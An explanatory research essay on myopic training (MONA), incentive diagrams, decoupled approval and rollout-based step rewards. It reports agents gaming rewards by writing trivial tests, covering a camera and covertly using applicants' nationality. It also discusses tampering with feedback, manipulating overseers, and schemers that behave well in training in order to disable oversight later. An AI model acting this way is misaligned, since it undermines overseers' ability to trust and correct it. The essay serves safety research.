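*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes how to work out an agent's incentives from a graph. A *causal influence diagram* has a node for each decision, each relevant event or quantity, and each *utility*, a number that the agent's decisions should maximize. Arrows show what directly affects what. Even without any numbers, the graph shows which things an agent might benefit from observing or controlling. Different training methods can lead to different graphs for the same task, so developers can use the graphs to compare methods.

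The original definition of an incentive to control something covered anything the agent would gain from being able to set as it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this includes things the agent cannot control. A delivery robot, for example, would gain from dry roads but can't stop the rain.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X only if its decision can affect X and X in turn affects a utility. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers, so without such a chain, no choice of numbers produces the incentive.

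Farquhar and colleagues apply this test in Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, all later states, each of which affects a reward. All those rewards are utilities for the original action, so the agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the only utilities for an action are its immediate reward and its approval. The action still affects later rewards, but no arrow leads from them to a utility for that action. They conclude that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate result of its action and the current reward and approval, but on nothing later.

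In the camera example, ordinary training links Block, through the covered camera, to the 1.98 reward for scoring twice. Under MONA, the 1.98 counts only towards the choice at K. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval. It could gain by making a human rater think that its action will turn out well.

### Why the theorem does not rule out hacking

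The reward forecaster rates Block at 1.97 before the agent has scored anything. The actual 1.98 at K has no effect on her rating, so the theorem applies to an agent trained on her approval. That agent still covers the camera and scores twice. It takes the actions that lead to the highest later rewards even though it has no incentive to control those rewards.

Her score can match a later reward without depending on it. The rules of the grid and the agent's policy determine what will happen at K, and she knows both, so she can use them to forecast the outcome.

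The two signals differ if something unexpected happens after she has given the score. Suppose somebody adds a third box while the agent is covering the camera, and the agent earns 2.97 at K by pushing in all three. Outcome-based training would credit Block with −0.01 + 2.97 = 2.96, but her score would still be 1.97. If somebody removed the second box instead, outcome-based training would credit Block with 0.98, and her score would again be 1.97. Myopic training therefore gives the agent nothing for the part of a hack's reward that the overseer failed to forecast. If she forecasts all of it, the missing arrow makes no difference to what the agent learns.

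The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about the length of training episodes in *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023). He defines the *incentivized episode* as the period over which an action's consequences can causally influence training. He then imagines someone who can perfectly predict how many gold coins an action will lead to. Training on the predictions could produce the same updates as waiting and counting the coins, as if information had travelled back in time. Carlsmith chooses not to count predictions as lengthening the episode, but he warns that training on them is one way to make an agent optimize for the distant future using short episodes.

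The theorem also depends on having the right diagram. *Agent Incentives* compares two diagrams of the same situation, one of which omits an arrow for a real causal influence, and the incentive appears only in the complete diagram. If approval is exact, a developer could easily miss such an arrow, because scores and outcomes match whether or not the overseer looks at the outcomes. To know whether the arrow belongs in the diagram, the developer has to know how the overseer arrives at her scores.

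A training algorithm can also introduce an influence that the developer did not expect. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The training ignored rewards on later days, so it should have taught agents to take the 1. A simple policy gradient method did, but some agents trained by *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, learned to give almost 90% of the time.

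The likely explanation is that an agent that usually gives will often receive 10 because of the previous day's gift. If it averages each action's rewards over all days, giving can look better than taking. If it kept separate estimates for days that follow a gift and days that don't, taking would look better on both, by 11 to 10 after a gift and by 1 to 0 otherwise. Leaving relevant information out of the state can therefore undo the effect of setting the discount factor to 0.

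Selecting between agents could also bring outcomes back into the process. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice earlier games for an advantage in the last one. Similarly, developers could train several agents with MONA and keep the one with the highest total measured reward. Carlsmith expects such pressures to be much weaker in many cases than those from the main training updates.

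### Agents that can change their own feedback

Ngo acknowledges that his equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training process. If the agent can raise the numbers recorded at certain steps, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching those steps, while myopic training does not.

The camera example shows this if we add an action at K called Tamper, which ends the episode. The intended-value forecaster's scores and the equivalent reward function that Ngo's formula derives from them would both assign Tamper 0. But taking Tamper adds 100 to whatever number the training process records on that step.

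| Training | Can the agent tamper? | Detour at S | Block at S | What the agent does from S | What it does if it starts at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or myopic | No | 1.50 | 0.98 | Detour | Finish once |
| Ordinary | Yes | 1.50 | 99.99 | Block, then Tamper | Tamper |
| Myopic | Yes | 1.50 | 0.98 | Detour | Tamper |

Only ordinary training gives the agent a reason to go to K, as with an isolated scoring mistake there. The overseer's scores are exactly right by the designer's standards, so this advantage of myopic training does not come from a mistake in her forecasts. If she instead forecast the recorded number, including the extra 100, she would give Block a score of 99.99 and lead a myopic agent to K as well.

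Ngo adds that myopic agents could still learn to tamper consistently, but that this would probably require a more specific kind of tampering. The agent might have to change how the approval function judges a whole group of related states, rather than just raise the current score.

Ngo doubts that the exception, in which an agent tampers with its own training, matters much in practice. He thinks that with even basic precautions, an agent would struggle to find and modify the code that trains it, and would be very unlikely to do so by random exploration. An agent that managed it would probably already have understood what it was doing and intended to tamper. To be a serious danger, it would also have to stop people from shutting it down. Ngo concludes that developers need to prevent such intentions from forming, and he doesn't expect myopic training to help much with that. He describes some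 of this reasoning as very speculative.

Ngo's argument is plausible for an agent that would have to break into the training code. It is weaker when the task itself gives the agent influence over how it is evaluated. In one of MONA's test environments, an agent can write the tests that will grade its code, and in another it can push a box in front of a camera. Value iteration, an algorithm with no intentions, found the camera hack. Ngo also makes an exception for manipulating human overseers, which he discusses in a separate argument. He thinks an agent could begin to do this by small steps.

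### How decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering

A myopic agent at K still has an incentive to tamper because tampering raises the score for that same action. Uesato, Kumar, Ngo and colleagues (2020) propose a way to remove this incentive in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other. Training uses the approval score only to change the probability of the action the agent asked about.

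Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives on that step. It currently does each half the time.

| What the agent gets a score for | Average score for working | Average score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The action it carries out | 1 | 10 |
| A separate action | 6 | 5 |
| A separate action, but the button raises only scores for pressing | 1 | 5 |

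When the agent gets a score for the action it carries out, training teaches it to press the button. When it instead asks for a score on a separately chosen action, pressing the button adds 5 on average to the scores for both pressing and working, so working still scores 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected policy gradient update is then the same as it would be without tampering, because adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't change the update.

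Their proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score no matter which action the agent asks about. The last row of the table shows a case where this assumption fails: the button raises only the scores for pressing it, and the agent learns to press it even with decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't fit the assumption. They also point out that learning is impossible if tampering can change feedback arbitrarily, since the agent might then receive the same score for everything.

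The method also takes some care to implement. Its Q-learning version has to correct for how often the agent asks about each action, and without this correction the agent can learn to tamper.

In a simpler but impractical alternative to decoupled approval, the agent describes each action and waits for a person to score it before acting. The action can't corrupt its own score because the score is given first. Decoupled approval gives a similar protection without making the agent wait for every judgement.

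Uesato and colleagues tested their algorithms in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still did well on the task. The overseer did not have to recognize tampering, because her scores contained no information about it. But the scores were synthetic, designed so that choosing the action with the highest approval at each step would also maximize the long-term return. Uesato and colleagues make the same assumption about the human overseer in their theory. The experiment is good evidence that decoupling can help when approval is accurate, but it doesn't test how an agent would behave with an overseer who misjudges the long-term value of actions.

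MONA does not include decoupling, so under Theorem 3.1 the agent still has an incentive to control its current approval. The two methods could complement each other in the camera example. Myopic training removes the reward for going to K to tamper, and decoupled approval would remove the reward for tampering at K, so an agent that started there would finish once.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted reasoning

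Given the equivalence, Ngo also sees no reason to expect that myopic training will produce an agent that thinks myopically. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can benefit from planning a route to a high-reward state. An agent trained myopically on Q* can benefit from the same planning, because it has to recognize which action has the highest long-term value.

The agent doesn't have to plan under either training signal if the task is simple enough. On a small grid, it can store a number for each action in each state and choose the action with the highest number. A language model can't rely on a stored answer in a situation that didn't come up in training. Working out where each action leads is one way for it to predict what a far-sighted overseer would approve of.

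Shah agreed with Ngo about this. Ngo also considered "myopic thinking" too poorly defined to be a clear goal, and expected that ordinary training could produce it about as well as myopic training, or better.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, cares more about short-sighted thinking than about short-sighted training. He sees short-sighted thinking as a solution to *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well during training so it can pursue different goals later. Hubinger found it plausible that ordinary training could produce a short-sighted thinker, but he objected to Ngo's treatment of imitation as just another kind of approval.

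In the scheme Hubinger had in mind, training compares the agent's answer with that of an overseer such as HCH and penalizes the difference. The overseer may think hard about the long-term effects of her own answer, but she never judges how well the agent's answer would work. An answer that would manipulate her gets no reward for its effects, because training only measures how close it is to hers.

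An agent trained on the stand-in's approval would score twice if it reached K, but an agent trained to imitate her would finish once, because that is what she would do. But the imitator would also copy her limitations. If she could forecast the detour correctly but would still push the box herself, an agent trained on her approval would earn 1.50 and an imitator only 0.99.

Imitation fits Ngo's definition of approval if actions score higher the closer they are to the overseer's choice. His formula can then turn the score into a reward. But Hubinger replied that if the overseer also corrected her judgements later, as Ngo wanted, she would be evaluating the agent's answers again, and the scheme would no longer be imitation.

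Ngo accepted that his argument about manipulation does not apply to imitation, though he doubted that imitation would be competitive with other methods. He also asked why training would select an agent that works out how the overseer would pursue a goal, rather than one that pursues the goal itself. Hubinger replied that the difference matters because an agent that tries to minimize its penalties over many episodes might give simpler answers now to make its task easier later. This is a good reason to want an agent that only imitates, but it doesn't show that imitation training would produce one.

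Farquhar and colleagues list another danger among MONA's limitations. An agent could reason about its own goals and workings, then choose a single action that commits its future selves to a plan. Myopic training does not reward this, but an agent that is good in other ways might also think of it. Its goals may differ from its training reward, as happens when an agent learns a goal that fits the training tasks but leads to something else in new situations. Farquhar and colleagues don't think this will necessarily happen, but they consider it a reasonable concern, which they credit to discussions like the one Ngo started.

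### Which motivations training selects

An agent can forecast distant consequences without pursuing them. For example, a company might reward a model for actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-term profits. Carlsmith points out that this training could produce a model that pursues the immediate reward or one that pursues long-term profit. If the company judges actions well, both models would score highly.

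*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) offers a general way to think about this. It assumes that a motivation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training and developers to select it, and that some motivations are more likely than others from the start. The post describes three kinds that could do equally well in its simplest version:

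- *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- *Schemers* pursue a goal that selection would help them achieve later, such as gaining power after developers deploy them.
- *Kludges* combine many narrower motivations that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

The post also discusses process-based supervision, in which developers reward an agent's steps without looking at outcomes. This can weaken selection for agents that pursue outcomes, but not for schemers, because an agent that wants to be deployed can earn approval in order to get deployed.

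Even the first effect is doubtful when approval is accurate. The post describes developers who can't measure long-term progress in AI and therefore reward actions that they judge will contribute to it. A model that wants to advance AI would do well because the developers designed the reward to match that progress, even though the progress itself doesn't cause the model to be selected. Carlsmith likewise argues that training for long-term goals makes the motives behind scheming more likely, whether developers use long episodes or use short ones to train for long-term results.

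The camera example shows how little myopic training may do to discourage a far-sighted motive. Compare an agent that only wants approval for its current action with one that wants the highest total measured reward by the end of the episode. The second would always cover the camera and score twice. Its score at S depends on the overseer:

| Overseer | Highest score at S | Score for the agent that wants total measured reward | Cost of that motive at S |
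|---|---|---|---|
| Reward forecaster | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0 |
| Stand-in | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Intended-value forecaster | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The reward forecaster gives both agents the same scores, so training can't favour either one based on their behaviour. The stand-in and the intended-value forecaster discourage the agent that wants measured reward. But the intended-value forecaster would give the highest possible score to an agent that wanted to maximise total intended value. In general, if approval is exactly right by some standard, an agent that competently pursues the long-term total by that standard gets the highest score at every step.

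An agent that shared the designer's standards would be welcome, but it may behave the same way during training as an agent with other plans. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) emphasizes that agents that behave identically in training can behave very differently in deployment. An agent with habits suited to its training tasks would be unlikely to carry out an unprecedented strategy well, while one that wanted long-term power might try to disable oversight when it got the chance.

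Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, is more pessimistic about both kinds of training. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. An overseer who can see only these things will sometimes miss a lie. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying then works as a penalty for getting caught, and that a capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught. The same would apply to approval if the overseer judges only visible actions.

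Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he expects it to limit what agents can do. His secondary concern is that it might accidentally create long-term desires, which he presents only as a possibility. He also thinks that training chatbots on human feedback has a similar structure to MONA, which limits long-term power-seeking without necessarily eliminating it.

Shah replied that even ordinary training should encourage secret power-seeking only if the benefit arrives within the period over which the agent receives credit, which is currently quite short. Byrnes thought this would not hold for the brain-like systems he had in mind. He pointed out that his ten-year-old son had a 30-year career plan. The example shows that plans can extend far beyond the experience that shaped them, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen to an agent whose training rewards only one step at a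 time.

Language models may also have wider aims before reinforcement learning begins. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (Anders, 2026) suggests that they may at first pursue reward for every copy of themselves, because the texts they learn from often refer to an AI model as a single individual. These aims might survive if later training puts little pressure on them, and exact approval would put no direct pressure on such an aim as long as it led to the same actions.

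Other researchers expect training to favour the pursuit of reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers this plausible because reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means, though the same is true of some related goals. *Physics of RL* (2026) argues from a toy mathematical model that more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to dominate, even if it is rare at first. Under MONA, the corresponding habit would be to reason about what the overseer will approve of. Seeking her approval would be a myopic aim, but it would give the agent a motive to deceive her at every step.

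These arguments rely on causal diagrams, analogies and toy models rather than on comparisons of agents trained in the two ways. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which may matter more than anything training selects.

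## What happens when approval is built from outcomes

An overseer who doubts her own forecasts can let an episode run, or run a copy of it, and then score the action by what happened. Her scores become more accurate about the measured reward, and she needs to understand less about how the agent obtained it. If an agent can hack that reward, this kind of accuracy can bring back the hack even with myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model.

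### Six ways to construct approval

The MONA paper lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the simplified camera example, they give Block the following scores:

| Source of approval | What enters the score | Score for Block |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task | Her own plan | 0.98 |
| The overseer predicts the action's value if the agent carries on | Her expectations about the agent | 0.98 if she doesn't foresee the hack |
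| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | Whatever the predictor knows | 1.97 if it forecasts measured reward |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The reward she earns there | 0.98 |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The reward the agent earns there | 1.97 once the agent has learned to score twice |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | The recorded reward | 1.97 once the agent has learned to score twice |

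The stand-in from the earlier comparison is an overseer who predicts how she would finish the task herself. Her score doesn't depend on any outcome, and she approves the first move of a hack only if she would complete the hack herself or if the move looks good for some other reason. An overseer who instead predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on can also approve plans that she couldn't execute, so she approves any hack that she foresees and mistakes for a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues classify the approval in their main experiments as this second kind.

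She can also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market. The agent is then limited to plans that the predictor understands, but she may not understand them herself. As with the loan summaries, traders could price in a hack without telling anybody about it. Traders price an action without seeing its outcome, but if they are paid according to the measured reward, they learn from past outcomes to recognize whatever raises that reward, including hacks. The paper allows prediction markets, but the team behind it later warned against using a highly accurate predictor to foresee an outcome and then rating whether one likes it, because this restores the incentive for multi-step hacks.

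Approval depends directly on outcomes when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and reports the reward she got. The agent can then gain from a hack that she might complete without noticing, though not from one that she would almost never complete. Suppose that when the camera is covered, she accidentally knocks in the second box in a fraction p of her attempts. Block then earns 0.98 + 0.99p on average, which is more than Push earns if p is above about 1%. The agent would also have a reason to leave the second box where she is likely to bump into it.

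If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as under ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator can remove some hacks. For example, if the simulated camera could see through boxes, the simulated episode would end after the first box. Block would then score only 0.98, so the agent wouldn't learn to cover the real camera. Farquhar and colleagues consider this approach better than nothing, but they think it loses most of MONA's benefits and that a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

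Finally, the overseer can let the agent finish in the real environment and add up the rewards. According to the paper, MONA is then equivalent to regular reinforcement learning. The policy gradient shows why. Suppose training cuts an episode into one-step episodes and gives each action the score Gₜ, the return from that step onwards. With no discounting, the update is

Σₜ Gₜ ∂ log π(aₜ|sₜ)/∂θ

This is the same update that REINFORCE makes. In an episode where the agent blocks the camera and scores twice, both methods assign the two actions 1.97 and 1.98. Even if the training code uses a discount factor of 0 to exclude later rewards, the overseer has already included them in its approval.

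The six constructions can be ranked by safety only roughly. In the camera example, a market that forecasts measured reward is more dangerous than an overseer who plays out the task in a simulator, even though only the overseer observes an outcome. The danger also depends on whose behaviour follows the action and on which reward the score reflects. Farquhar and colleagues leave a comparison of the six constructions in a realistic setting to future work.

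### Two language-model tasks with identical rewards

The paper's two language-model tasks each have two steps. Both methods receive the same rewards, but only ordinary training credits the second reward to the first action. The agent in both tasks was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the programming task, Test-driven Development, another language model scores the agent's tests before the agent writes its code. The team used 649 short Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act like a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

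Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent was already writing narrower tests. By about 500 steps it was repeating a single trivial test ten times. When a problem asked it to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It had a small extra incentive to skip the sorting, because the reward fell by 0.002 for each character of code and calling Python's sorting function takes eight more characters. The MONA agent called the function. It had also tried multi-step hacks during training, but they were not reinforced.

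The other task, Loan Application, has a known limit on the average reward an agent can get without cheating. The team generated applications and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They reversed 30% of the labels at random, then assigned nationalities that matched the final labels exactly. An agent using only permitted information can therefore be right about 70% of the time, while one that uses nationality can always be right. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without nationality and 1 with it.

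Over five seeds, the MONA agent received a reward of roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent received more. The monitor for mentions of nationality gave both agents average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check what caused the difference in reward, the team changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct answer the same. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

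The approval seems to have done little in this task. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was probably disinclined to mention nationality even before this training. The monitor also checked only one narrow criterion and didn't judge how useful a summary would be. The loan result is therefore good evidence that a short horizon can prevent a hack, but we can learn little from it about how well an overseer's foresight can guide an agent.

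### Approval from a frozen policy

In another experiment on the loan task, the team kept the training myopic but changed the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, and let it make the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Playing an episode forward in this way is called a *rollout*. The agent's own decision at the second step did not affect the summary's score.

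Changing an applicant's nationality changed how well the agent did, as it had after ordinary reinforcement learning. The same myopic training had not produced this dependence on nationality when approval came from a language model that judged the summary itself.

The agent can earn an average reward of at most 0.4 for the decision if its summary contains no information about nationality, but would earn 1 if the summary always led the frozen model to the correct label. A monitor that saw nothing wrong with either summary would score them equally. Rollouts would score the second higher, even though nobody had judged it to be a better summary.

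This approval estimates Q^μ, with the frozen model as the continuation policy μ. The frozen model gave less protection than the fixed expert in the camera example because its decisions already depended on how the agent wrote the summary, so the agent could exploit it by changing only the first step.

To test whether the hack in the original loan experiment needed two steps, the team gave summaries from different stages of training to a frozen model and measured how much of the agent's reward was lost when that model made the decisions. For example, if the agent earned 0.8 and the frozen model earned 0.6 from the same summaries, the loss would be 25%. Under ordinary training, the loss was small at first and then grew. The agent had apparently first learned a hack that worked on an unmodified decision-maker, and later a more profitable one that relied on its own behaviour at the second step.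 Approval from a frozen policy removes the reward for this later coordination but still rewards the earlier hack.

The MONA agent lost about half its reward in the same comparison, even though it was not hacking. It had learned to write neutral summaries and then make good decisions from them, and the frozen model had not learned to make those decisions. A large loss shows only that the agent's second step matters, so the team also needed the test with changed nationalities to tell a coordinated hack from legitimate skill.

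Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. But an overseer who could perfectly predict the frozen model's measured reward without looking at any rollouts would give the same average scores as one who used them, and would teach the same hack. Rollouts are dangerous here because they let anyone reach that accuracy without noticing why some summaries get higher reward.

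If the team had scored the frozen model's decisions by the applicants' finances alone, a summary that revealed nationality would have had no advantage over a clear and honest one. They could have done this easily because they had put the flaw into the reward themselves. A developer who doesn't know about a flaw can't correct for it this way, and the paper's advice is meant for developers in that position.

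### What two-step tasks can and cannot test

A two-step task makes the cause of a hack easy to identify, because training can credit only one later reward to an earlier action. These experiments also show the effect in language models trained by policy gradients, whereas Camera Dropbox used a small grid.

But an overseer in such a task only has to look one step ahead, so her errors can't accumulate. The task also has no horizon between fully myopic and ordinary training. So the results can't show whether approval could guide an agent through fifty steps, or whether a horizon of five would be safe in a task that takes twenty.

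The tasks also provide little evidence about how often hacks occur, because the team designed them to produce hacks. In early versions of the programming task, the model had little tendency to hack, and both methods led to safe behaviour. The team also built an auction game with much longer episodes, in which they expected agents under ordinary training to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with the learning setup and describe the results as inconclusive.

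Some hacks also fit into the second step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognizes each of its tests and returns the expected answer, and MONA would reward this as much as ordinary training does. Neither task includes a surprising but legitimate strategy, like Detour in the camera example, that only training on outcomes would find. In the loan task, the extra reward available to ordinary training comes entirely from the forbidden information. The experiments therefore don't show how much useful performance MONA would lose when the measured reward is right.

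### Scoring actions after seeing the whole episode

One way to reduce that sacrifice came up in the discussion of Ngo's 2020 essay. Ngo had argued that having to predict consequences puts the overseer at a serious disadvantage. Shah replied that the overseer could wait until the episode ends and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. The training algorithm would still be myopic, because it would not pass reward back to earlier steps. Ngo added the idea to his essay under the name "semi-myopia".

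In the camera example, waiting would help the stand-in. She scored Detour at 0.20 because she expected to get lost, but after watching the agent complete it, she could raise the score to 1.50. Her score for Block depends on what she sees and understands. If she sees both boxes go in and recognizes the harm, she can score Block at −1.01, its full intended value. If she sees only the recorded total, she will score it at 1.97.

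Ngo's objection concerned cases like the latter. Suppose an agent misleads the overseer, through a series of actions, into thinking the final state is excellent. If she looks back over the episode, she will approve of every action that led there. Ordinary training would also reinforce those earlier actions if the last one received a high reward, so it makes little difference whether she or the algorithm assigns the credit.

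Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over N actions should not wait that long before scoring. But his comparison assumed that the overseer has the same information under both methods, so if she can wait before giving rewards, she can also wait before giving approval. Ngo answered that ordinary training doesn't require her to look back. When an agent sends an email, for example, she can give a reward of 0, then give a positive reward when a good reply arrives. The algorithm passes the credit back to the decision to send the email. Shah pointed out that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms already wait until an episode is over before they use its rewards, so scoring actions at that point would require no change to them.

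Their views ended up fairly close. Ngo accepted that semi-myopia reduces the disadvantage of having to predict consequences, but thought it also makes manipulation easier. He is right that the name "myopic" can mislead here. In a causal diagram of this scheme, an arrow leads from later states to the approval of an earlier action, so the agent can have an incentive to control those states. Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper doesn't apply, because it assumes there is no such arrow.

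Ngo also doubted that scoring early would be enough to prevent manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the novel and whether readers will enjoy it. If she predicts the propaganda in detail, it may influence her too, and if she runs a copy of the agent to see what it would write, she will read the propaganda in full.

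The overseer might predict the plot well enough to judge the novel but not well enough to reproduce the propaganda. Ngo thought this was possible but unlikely to help in general, because many useful plans also depend on details. An overseer who wants a rocket can't approve of making particular nuts and bolts until she knows which ones it will need months later. The argument is plausible if the overseer must evaluate an entire plan in detail, but less so if she can check that a particular part meets a specification.

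### When hindsight corrects a forecast

An agent can also corrupt a forecast within a single step by misleading the person who makes it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation. A shopper who rates advice at that point is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can raise the rating by making her too optimistic.

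Their remedy is to simulate the outcome before asking for feedback. A *world model* (a language model in their main experiments) predicts what happens after the shopper decides, and the evaluator sees this prediction before rating the conversation. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, the chatbot can't change the prediction by describing a product falsely, although it can still affect what the shopper buys.

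Liang and colleagues used a language model instead of human evaluators to train the chatbots. They tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with 200 human participants across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements they had been given. The measure of true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

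| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, but participants advised by the first model did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The experiment shows how harmful an agent's incentive to influence its current approval can be when that approval depends on a forecast the agent can distort.

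Farquhar and colleagues respond that misleading a rater in this way is a single-step hack, whereas they are concerned that hindsight can reward multi-step hacks. Their frozen-policy experiment is an example of this danger. They prefer to keep feedback based on foresight and to address single-step hacks by giving overseers better tools for judging each action.

In the shopping experiment, the customer learns from the outcome whether a television has the resolution she needs, so hindsight brings her rating closer to the intended value. The reward for the decision in the loan task is itself biased, so using outcomes there moves approval toward a mistaken standard. Each shopping task also involves only one purchase, which gives the chatbot little opportunity for a long hack, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need a more adaptive kind of simulation. Even in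 short tasks, a chatbot could benefit from hiding a fault that the simulated outcome doesn't reveal.

### Step rewards estimated from rollouts

Developers of language models for mathematics had been using rollouts to score individual steps before MONA. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step in a solution as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They estimate this by having another model, the "completer", finish the solution several times from that point, and checking the answers. With N completions, they consider two labels:

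soft label = the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches it, and 0 otherwise

If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the soft label is an unbiased estimate of the value Q^μ, where μ is the completer. The hard label instead estimates the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − v)^N if each attempt succeeds with probability v. With the eight completions Wang and colleagues used, a step with a 10% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time, and a step with a 50% chance gets it more than 99% of the time. The soft label distinguishes these steps better but is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the second step.

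An agent trained myopically on soft labels is in much the same position as the agent in the frozen-policy experiment. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out this way of producing approval, including Math-Shepherd by name. If the developer also kept replacing the completer with the latest version of the agent, the labels would estimate Q^π, and training would move towards the outcome-based optimum by policy iteration.

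Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on hard labels and used its scores as rewards after each step in ordinary, non-myopic reinforcement learning. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for training on outcomes alone. Accuracy improved even though this method risks counting future outcomes repeatedly. Jia and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as an example of using action values as rewards, and construct a task in which doing so loses at least a third of the largest possible total reward. Their result shows that the practice can fail badly, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

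Step rewards can also come from outcomes without any rollouts. To prove their result about learning from total rewards, Jia and colleagues start with recorded episodes that have only a total reward. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible, then use it to fill in the missing step rewards. Any hack that raised the recorded totals would also raise the reconstructed rewards, so having a reward for each step isn't evidence that somebody judged the steps.

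*Process supervision* can therefore refer to different things. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) reserves the term for labels that mark whether each step is valid. It defines outcome supervision as the case where a learner sees every step but can infer the steps' validity only from the final result. Under these definitions, labels from rollouts are outcome supervision, since they contain no information about a step beyond its effect on the answer. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) openly describes its scores as the success rate from the current state. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a "process reward model" directly on such estimates from about 200,000 solutions, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still uses the same soft and hard labels as Math-Shepherd.

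The difference shows up in practice. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on labels from completions, from a language model that judged each step, and from people. In one test, the models had to find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there was none. Their score was the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. In the other test, they had to choose the best of eight solutions, and were scored only on whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct.

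| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding mistakes | Correct answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Labels from completions gave the best results for choosing answers and the worst for finding mistakes, even though their dataset was much larger than the human one. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences in finding mistakes are much larger. Zhang and colleagues explain that a completer can reach the correct answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a correct one. A label based on completions can therefore predict the answer accurately and still be a poor measure of the reasoning.

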